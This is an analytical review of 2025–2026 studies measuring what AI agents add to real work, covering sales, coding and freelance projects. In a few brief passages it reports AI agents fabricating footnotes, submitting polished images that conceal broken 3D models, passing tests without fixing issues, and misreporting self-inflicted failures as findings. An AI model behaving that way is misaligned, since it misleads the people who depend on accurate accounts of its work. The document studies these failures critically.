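*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the most recent sales trial, compared an AI agent with human staff, which Fang and colleagues' chatbot trial did not. It tested Javo, a sales agent, on 100 live websites from May to September 2026. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no agent, Javo, or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and on 20 of the sites some visitors got the usual human chat staff. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% bought something or became a sales lead with Javo, compared with 11.20% with human staff. Each conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with human staff.

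If these figures are right, they are the best evidence so far that an agent can match people at selling. But Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and the paper mentions no registration or independent statistical review. The design section allows Javo to be at most 10% behind people to count as no worse, while the results section uses 7%. Javo passes either test, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from −5% to +6%, but without a registered plan readers can't check which limit was chosen in advance.

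Some of the results are also hard to reconcile with each other. Revenue per visitor with Javo was 10.0% higher than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent, so the GPT-5.2 agent must have reduced revenue per visitor by about 6% compared with no agent (1.100 / 1.169 ≈ 0.94). That would be a remarkable finding, but none of the paper's listed hypotheses addresses it.

The 16.9% is also odd because the two agents looked identical until a visitor sent a message, and only 8% of visitors did. Among those visitors, Javo raised the rate of purchases and leads by 21.6%. For that to lift revenue across all visitors by 16.9%, the 8% would have to account for about 78% of revenue (0.169 / 0.216), unless Javo also got them to spend much more per order. The paper's planning assumptions imply that these visitors would make about 29% of purchases. The gap may have a legitimate explanation,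 such as the way the analysis averages across sites, but a buyer should see the raw data before relying on the 10%.

As Tannenbaum acknowledges, the comparison with human staff isn't fully randomised either. Visitors were randomly assigned a chat window but chose whether to use it, and those who open a chat with an AI may differ from those who open one with a named member of staff.

#### Trials without results

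More trials are coming. Researchers at Harvard Business School registered *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, planned for February 2026, which compares ways of building and governing agents inside a large enterprise. A University of Cologne team registered *Justification for AI Use* (2025), on outbound service calls in which an AI handles the whole conversation unless it needs to transfer the customer. The Cologne trial randomly varies the introduction customers hear. Because the AI makes the calls in both groups, the trial can show whether a better introduction keeps people on the phone, but it can't compare the AI's performance with a person's.

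## Measuring what coding agents add

Coding agents have left better records than any other kind of AI agent because software developers already log their work. To change a shared codebase, a developer submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague can review and merge into the main version. GitHub and similar sites keep a dated record of each step. Researchers can therefore count changes across thousands of companies, but they need experiments and human reviewers to find out how long the work took and whether the code was any good.

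### METR's first trial, early 2025

The best-known experiment came from the evaluator METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to. Each developer listed real tasks from a project they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided for each of the 246 tasks whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is a ratio of average times:

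S = (time with AI allowed / time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast a 24% reduction in time, and after finishing they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into three. But the setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years, so they needed little help navigating the code. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five.

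The trial measured assistance rather than agents, and its models are now several generations old, so buyers can't use it to judge whether agents slow developers down in 2026. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is more useful today, because many claims about coding agents still rely on developers' own estimates of the time they saved.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

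In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, covering 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new developers (interval −15% to +9%).

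Both intervals include zero, so the tools may have had no effect in either group. The +19% figure covers all 16 original developers and the −18% figure covers only the 10 who agreed to come back, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of how much the tools improved.

METR (2026) considers the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because of selection effects. By late 2025 many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, as the coin flip required. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

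Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial includes one task that takes 50 minutes with AI and five that take 100. The average is about 92 minutes, so the measured saving is only about 8%.

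METR's other problems don't all push the same way:

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who dislike working without AI refused to take part | Too small, because those who expect most from AI are missing |
| Developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand | Too small, as in the example |
| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too small, because keen AI users had less reason to accept the coin flip |
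| Some developers abandoned tasks when they couldn't use AI | Too small if they gave up on the slowest ones |
| Developers did other work while their agents ran, which made time hard to log | Either: counting the wait makes AI look slow, while ignoring the cost of switching makes it look fast |
| The finished code differed in quality, tests or documentation | Unknown, since the two conditions no longer produced the same thing |

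METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI will speed up, and in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the outside analyst TFD used METR's published data to estimate a 6% time saving across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. Developers therefore seem to have had some ability to predict where AI would save more time, although TFD chose the one-hour threshold after seeing that higher thresholds gave bigger differences. TFD also made a rough, deliberately high estimate by assuming that half the data was missing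 and that the missing half resembled the most favourable results in the sample. This gave a saving of 20%, which is still modest.

Task selection may also have affected the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the 19% slowdown was somewhat overstated. He also thought the models had improved so much within months that a slowdown was now much harder to believe.

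### What METR measured next

METR has since tried methods that don't require developers to give up AI on their own work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

The two can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, even though the project barely needed one. Tripled speed also means a 67% cut in task time, far more than the 38% at the favourable end of the returning developers' interval. Selection could explain part of that difference, as could the kind of overestimate METR had found before. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier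 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants did the same task, so they could not hold back tasks that suited AI. They had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

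The difference between the two models is large, but no group worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show what either model adds to a person working alone. Unlike much commercial software work, the task also has a single numerical score, which makes it easy for an agent to try something, measure the result and try again.

METR's other major measurement of 2026 was of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how quickly a developer finishes a job. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

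### Merged changes, reverts and maintenance

Observational studies avoid the recruitment problem by using records of work that people did anyway. They cover far more developers than METR's trials, but companies choose when to adopt an agent, so the comparison groups aren't random. The studies also measure different things:

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | Changes that someone accepted into the codebase | Their size, value and later problems |
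| Reverts | Merged changes that someone later undid | Faults that nobody noticed, or that developers repaired with a further change |
| Bug fixes | Changes made to correct faults | Whether the faults were new, and any that nobody fixed |
| Maintenance measures, such as code complexity | How hard the code will be to understand and change | Whether users got anything useful |
| Resolved issues | Pieces of planned work that the team finished | Differences in how teams divide up their work |

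In 2025 Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default. The trade publication LeadDev puts the sample at tens of thousands of developers in 1,000 organisations. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's summary of the results on Cursor's own site, reports that companies already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend among organisations that didn't use it. The average size of a merged pull request didn't change significantly, so developers probably weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

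The share of changes that companies reverted didn't change significantly either, and the bug-fix rate fell slightly. But at the same revert rate, a company that used to merge 1,000 changes a month and revert 20 would now merge 1,390 and revert about 28. The comparison may also overstate the agent's effect, since companies that chose Cursor early may have been changing faster in other ways.

Researchers at Microsoft found a smaller effect in an early 2026 rollout of two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted for the four months studied, according to *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so it has an interest in the result.

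#### Why more code hasn't meant as much more software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measured finished work as well as code written. It used records up to March 2026 from 718 firms, supplied by Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of issues resolved (which usually means that the code has gone live) and the number of projects or features completed rose only slightly, and both increases could have been due to chance.

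Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase in finished output of more than 12%, but a gain of 5% or 10% would still fit their data. They also checked whether firms had moved to bigger issues, which would hide a real gain, and found no sign that they had. The delay seems to come from code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. If agents produce 23% more changes for the same number of reviewers, some of the time saved in writing code is lost waiting for review.

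*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found the same pattern with larger numbers. Autocomplete tools raised commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Autonomous agents therefore raised commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level, a further gain of about 17%, so an advertisement that credited them with the full 180% would be wrong.

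The 180% rise in commits shrank to a 50% rise in the number of projects. The researchers explain this by treating AI and human effort as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. In a standard production function with equal weights, that elasticity gives:

Output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the AI's contribution and H the human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI would raise it by no more than 26%. (The equal weights are for illustration, so these aren't the study's own estimates.)

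The study doesn't show how much finished software autonomous agents add. It didn't estimate the agents' effect on releases because, as MIT Sloan explains, they can't release software directly. In four app marketplaces, the study found more new apps but no increase in total use.

#### Later code quality

Code can get steadily harder to work on even when the revert rate is low. Developers rarely revert a change just because it duplicates 50 existing lines, but the next developer then has two copies to update. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), later retitled *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. It found that development sped up in the short term, but the code became more complex in the long term.

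This doesn't contradict Sarkar's finding, because reverts barely reflect complexity. Companies with paid reviewers may also control complexity better than volunteer projects. Even so, a buyer who counts merged changes during a two-month pilot will see the benefit but miss most of the downside.

### From passing a test to being accepted

Vendors often advertise coding agents with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The agent writes a patch, a set of edits meant to fix the issue, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR (2026) checked how many of the passing patches the projects' maintainers would accept.

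Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, evidently because reviewers disagree with one another or with their project's past decisions. METR therefore divided every AI acceptance rate by 0.68.

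Suppose an agent's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 issues and the maintainers would merge 20 of them. The raw acceptance rate is 20%, and the adjusted rate is 20% / 0.68, or about 29%. That is roughly half the benchmark score, close to what METR found. In METR's results, the adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, and without the adjustment the gap was 35 points. The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

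Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, which may take ten minutes to tidy. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem even though they passed the tests, and these could cause harm if a company relied on the tests alone.

METR doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after a review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, though METR's instruction to overlook missing tests favoured the AI. Models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5 may do better. OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular fix may also reject other valid fixes, but METR found this on only 1 of the 27 issues it checked.

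#### Who does the accepting

Acceptance rates on live projects can look much better. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* cites a study of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, of which 83.8% were merged. Those developers chose which tasks to give the agent and could correct its work or discard failures before opening a pull request. METR's maintainers, by contrast, saw first attempts at tasks that nobody had picked to suit the agents.

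A merge may not involve an independent reviewer either. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard examined who had merged a sample of 2,019 pull requests. Pipeline Mag reports that developers merged their own pull requests in about 95% of cases, and that 90% of the pull requests had no approval from another account. In that sample, a merge mostly means that the developer considered the work done.

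Hua's main question was whether a better model gets more work merged. An American export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, so its users switched to weaker models, mostly Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero.

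METR's pilot, in which Fable 5 users reached the same point in 4.4 hours instead of eight, seems to conflict with Hua's result, but METR chose a demanding task on which a better agent could keep making progress. Hua suggests that the older model can already handle the tasks developers usually give agents. Merge rates also don't measure whether a developer finished in half the time or used the stronger model to attempt something harder. Hua's data come from public projects, and only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model used, so the result may not apply inside companies.

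Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues at Cursor worked with Sarkar on *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, which used data from 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. They found that better models increased demand for AI. Cursor gains from that demand whether or not its customers finish more software.

### Devin, 2024 to 2026

When Cognition launched its agent Devin in March 2024, it reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues it tried on SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. In January 2025 the research company Answer.AI published the results of using Devin for a month on the company's own work. Devin succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

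Devin succeeded at 3 of the 20 tasks in this trial, or 15%, which is almost exactly the rate Cognition had published, even though people often cite the trial as a refutation of Cognition's claim. With only 20 tasks, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 5% to 36%. The trial did contradict the description of Devin as an engineer that could work on its own. Answer.AI's staff also couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, so they couldn't give Devin only the ones it was good at.

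The trial tested a product from late 2024, and many developers now use autonomous coding agents routinely. Cursor reports that in June 2026, between 59% and 67% of the pull requests from its cloud agents, which work on remote computers much as Devin does, were merged. That figure isn't comparable with Answer.AI's 15% because it excludes conversations that never produced a pull request. If, for example, 40% of conversations produced one and 60% of those were merged, only 24% of conversations would end in merged code. The rest might not all be failures, since some users may only have wanted a question answered.

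A buyer can get a comparable figure by repeating Answer.AI's trial with a current agent. The buyer should list the tasks before anyone tries them and log the human time spent on every attempt, including failures. Someone other than the person running the agent should decide which results to accept.

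## Testing agents on real paid and internal work

Answer.AI's month-long test of Devin covered 20 tasks at one company. Other organisations have since tested agents on real work in architecture, video, marketing and research. The tester collects work that a client has already paid for, along with the client's brief and any accompanying files. The agent receives the same brief and files and produces its own version. A person then compares the two versions and judges whether the client would have accepted the agent's.

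The score is the rate of accepted completions, so a result that looks finished but is unusable counts as a failure. The tester also decides which work the agent gets. Alibaba gave the agent only the 5.8% of chats that the company considered suitable, and many companies' published figures are based on a similar selection. A freelance job from three years ago was not selected this way, because nobody commissioned it with agents in mind.

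### The Remote Labor Index

The best-known test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere, removed unsuitable ones and kept 240 projects in 23 fields. In one project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom.

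The human versions of the 240 projects cost a total of $143,991, or about $600 each. (The paper gives a mean of $632.60, which doesn't match its total.) The median was only $200, but a few commissions that cost thousands raised the mean. The freelancers reported spending a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project.

Three evaluators look at each of the agent's results, usually for about 11 minutes, with the brief and the professional's version open beside it. They choose one of three verdicts:

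1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's version.

The majority decides each project's score, and the automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project but dropped them because a design could satisfy the items and still look amateurish.

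The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Almost everything failed in the first round, and two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every result that evaluators had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard. This protects against scores that are too high, but not against evaluators who reject good work.

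The Remote Labor Index judges each agent's work against a professional's version, so people score 100% by definition. Nobody gave the same 240 briefs to a second set of freelancers, who would probably have scored below 100%, given that METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches. The evaluators on the Remote Labor Index also know which version is the human one, unlike METR's maintainers.

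#### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In the first results, from October 2025, the top scorer was Manus, a general-purpose agent that completed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Most of the six were small jobs. The human-made versions had cost $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, so Manus completed only 1.2% of the work by value.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher scores in July 2026. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached 4.17%, and all three of the newly tested models beat it:

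| Model | Automation rate | Projects completed | Spending cap per project | Maximum cost per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150 | $947 |

With 240 projects, a standard 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 12% to 21%. The improvement since October is therefore far too large to be chance, but it doesn't come from the models alone, because the testers also gave the agents a much better harness. Each agent worked on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound. It had up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor if the job needed one.

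The most useful addition was a worker-critic loop, which the Center for AI Safety included because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. One agent does the work, and another reviews it as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and checking them against the brief. The worker revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. A company that uses Fable 5 without a critic and on a lower budget should expect less than 15.8%.

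Fable 5 had a spending cap three times that of the other two models because its tokens (the chunks of text AI companies bill for) cost more. The last column of the table shows the cap divided by the automation rate. Real costs were lower, since the testers set the caps so that most projects would finish under them. A client who ran Fable 5 on every project could pay up to $947 for each acceptable result, compared with an average of $600 for a project done by a person. The client would also need somebody to find the 38 acceptable results among the 240.

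The benchmark's cost measure, "autoflation", is the percentage saved across all the projects by using the cheapest method that works for each one. Where the agent fails, the formula uses the human price and leaves out the money spent on the failed attempt. Autoflation is therefore the saving for a client who knows in advance which projects the agent will complete. Answer.AI's staff couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete, and few clients could predict whether an agent would complete a floor plan.

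#### The 16.1% figure

Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the testers had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing ones, its score would have been 14.6%. These percentages fit only one set of whole numbers:

- 35 successes out of 218 is 16.1%.
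- 35 out of 240 is 14.6%.
- 38 out of 240 is 15.8%, the figure that the Center for AI Safety now publishes.

So Fable 5 apparently completed 3 of the last 22 projects, or 14%, which is close to its rate on the others. This is consistent with *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, which reports that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty.

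Older scores are also still in circulation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a page in its catalogue of benchmarks, describes scores as being in the low single digits, which was true until the July results. The same page labels the benchmark "Not enough info", one of three verdicts Epoch AI uses in its reviews of tests. The July results are now out of date too, because they don't cover Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. An agent built on one of these models would probably score higher.

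#### How the agents fail

Mazeika and colleagues sorted about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents by what was wrong with the work. A single result could have several faults:

- **Poor quality (45.6%).** Some agents drew illustrations out of basic shapes, as a child might, or supplied a robotic voice-over.
- **Incomplete work (35.7%).** One video ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.
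- **Corrupted or unusable files (17.6%).** Some of these were empty.
- **Inconsistencies (14.8%).** A house might change its appearance from one view to the next.

The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. For example, agents could separate a singer's voice from the backing track or make sound effects for a retro video game. They did worst where they had to check their own work by looking at it or using it, as in architecture and game development. In the 2026 round, success rates didn't fall as the time a human needed for the job rose.

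The 2026 failures are harder to spot. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but only someone who opened its 3D model would have seen that the model was untextured and misshapen. An automated judge that the testers tried gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score. Fable 5 produced a good-looking engagement ring for another client, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety illustrates its results with three of Fable 5's projects and considers none of them acceptable as finished work.

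A client can see at a glance that an 8-second video is wrong, but one who only glances at the ring may pay for it and learn about the prongs from a jeweller. As agents improve, their failures can therefore take longer to find, and checking their work takes more skill.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

A company can run the same kind of test on its own tasks, where the staff who normally do them know what a good result looks like. Epoch AI has done this three times in 2026.

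The first attempt, in February, was informal. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three of his own tasks, and none of the results was good enough to use:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments in total, he still thought it would be easier to start again.
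- ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied an article into the publishing platform Substack but made up the footnotes.

The last task is tedious for a person but not difficult. For each task, Ho estimated a 5% to 10% chance that an AI would do it to his standard by the end of 2026. He thought AI would more likely than not be able to do all three by early 2029.

#### October 2026

In the October test, which was much more systematic, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

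For each task, Epoch AI wrote a rubric listing the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, then graded the models' work by hand. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it included so much information that the point was lost, whereas a human designer's version was clean and simple.

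#### Why 65% is still a rejection

Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. The 65% figure therefore does not mean that the model can do about two thirds of the work, or that two thirds of its results were usable.

For one experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot study of other AI models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like that might meet most of a rubric's requirements, with a sensible question, working code and clear charts, even though its main conclusion is wrong.

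Long lists of requirements also make it harder for an agent to produce acceptable work. If a task has ten requirements that must all be met, and an agent meets each one 65% of the time with independent errors, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. At 82% per requirement, the chance is about 14%, and the agent would need about 93% to produce acceptable work half the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a rubric score can rise substantially before the acceptance rate rises much.

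The result may still be useful as a draft, but finding out which third of the requirements it misses can take a large share of the time needed to do the job from scratch, as Ho found with the newsletter article. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its test scores, and expect the effects to grow as more tasks cross the threshold. That seems plausible to me, although the test didn't measure how much time the drafts would have saved.

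Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

#### November 2026

Epoch AI published another round on 17 November, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no better than its predecessor in October. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, so the claim that the leading models score 65% was out of date within a month.

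Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The same work can therefore pass one standard and fail another, and a buyer who would otherwise have hired a contractor could reasonably use the contractor's standard, which is lower.

The "any task" finding should also be read with care, because Epoch AI removed the chart task when a model could do it. If a tester keeps removing the tasks that AI has learned to do, only tasks it can't do will remain. An estimate of how much of Epoch AI's work a model can do should include the chart task.

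Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any company that hopes to have agents check their own work. The Remote Labor Index's testers added a separate critic because of similar overoptimism.

These results come from about 11 tasks at one research organisation, whose staff set the standard and are unusually particular about charts. A marketing agency could repeat the test and get a very different result. But the test takes few resources to repeat, so a company can get the result it needs by running it on its own work.

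### Upwork's client jobs and AlphaEval

In both the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's October test, the agent works from the brief without human help. In November 2025 Upwork published a test that also measured how agents perform after an expert comments on their work. The test used more than 300 jobs that clients had posted and paid for on Upwork's marketplace, and agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experienced freelancers listed the criteria for each job, judged the agent's first attempt and explained what was wrong with it, and the agent then tried again.

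Upwork reported that expert feedback raised completion rates by up to 70%. This is the largest relative increase, not the share of jobs that agents completed. For example, a rise from 30% to 50% is a relative increase of 67%, but half the jobs would still fail.

Even without feedback, the agents did far better here than on the Remote Labor Index, mainly because Upwork had chosen simple, well-defined jobs at fixed prices under $500. Such jobs made up less than 6% of the value of business on the site, so, as at Alibaba, the good completion rate applied to only a small share of the work.

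The second attempt is evidence of how agents perform with expert help, since the freelancer who finds the faults has often done the part of the work that takes the most expertise. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the review takes compared with doing the job. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so it benefits from a finding that agents need human experts. That isn't a reason to dismiss the result, which agrees with what Epoch AI found, but the size of the gain deserves more caution than the finding that expert help improves the work.

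*AlphaEval* (2026) takes its 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business, instead of from a marketplace. The tasks keep some of the difficulties of real work, such as requirements that the client never wrote down and information scattered across several documents. It also tests whole products, such as Claude Code, and not just the models inside them. This is closer to what a buyer gets, and the same model can do much better in one harness than in another. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a desktop by clicking and typing.

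Only seven companies took part, so the average across the 94 tasks depends a good deal on which ones they were. A buyer would learn more from the results on tasks that resemble its own than from the overall score.

### Why expert-written tests give much higher scores

AI companies more often cite tests in which experts write the tasks. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compared each model's answer with a human one without knowing which was which. According to Epoch AI's account of Ho's experiment, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026.

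The same GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests count a tie with the professional as a success, so a softer scoring rule can't explain the gap. The work is very different, though. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can do by writing text or code. Mazeika and colleagues describe these tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web research. Much of the Remote Labor Index consists of 3D models, animation, audio and drawings, and its projects took people more than twice as long on average as the tasks in earlier comparable benchmarks. A law firm could therefore learn more from GDPval, while an architect's office could learn more from the Remote Labor Index.

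APEX-Agents is a harder expert-written test from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. It gives agents tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a person several hours, and they have to work across Google's office programs. In late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed these scores:

| Model | APEX-Agents score |
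|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% ± 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% ± 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% ± 5.1 |

Fable 5.1's similar scores of 68.6% here and 65% on Epoch AI's tasks are a coincidence, because the tasks and grading differ. Epoch AI scored the work at 65% but considered none of it acceptable.

Real briefs contain difficulties that an expert writing a benchmark task tends to remove, because the expert normally has to supply everything the model needs and know in advance what a correct answer contains. A client may leave something out, or ask for a result in three file formats that have to match each other. The input might be a photograph of a hand-drawn plan. Nobody designed the job to be graded, and the most important requirement may be that the result "looks professional".

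The difference is one of degree, though, because the real briefs have been through some tidying too. For the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who had done the job supplied the brief and files, and the researchers went back to ask for anything missing. They also left out several kinds of work altogether:

- jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring
- jobs that involve a team, such as project management
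- work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking
- work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming

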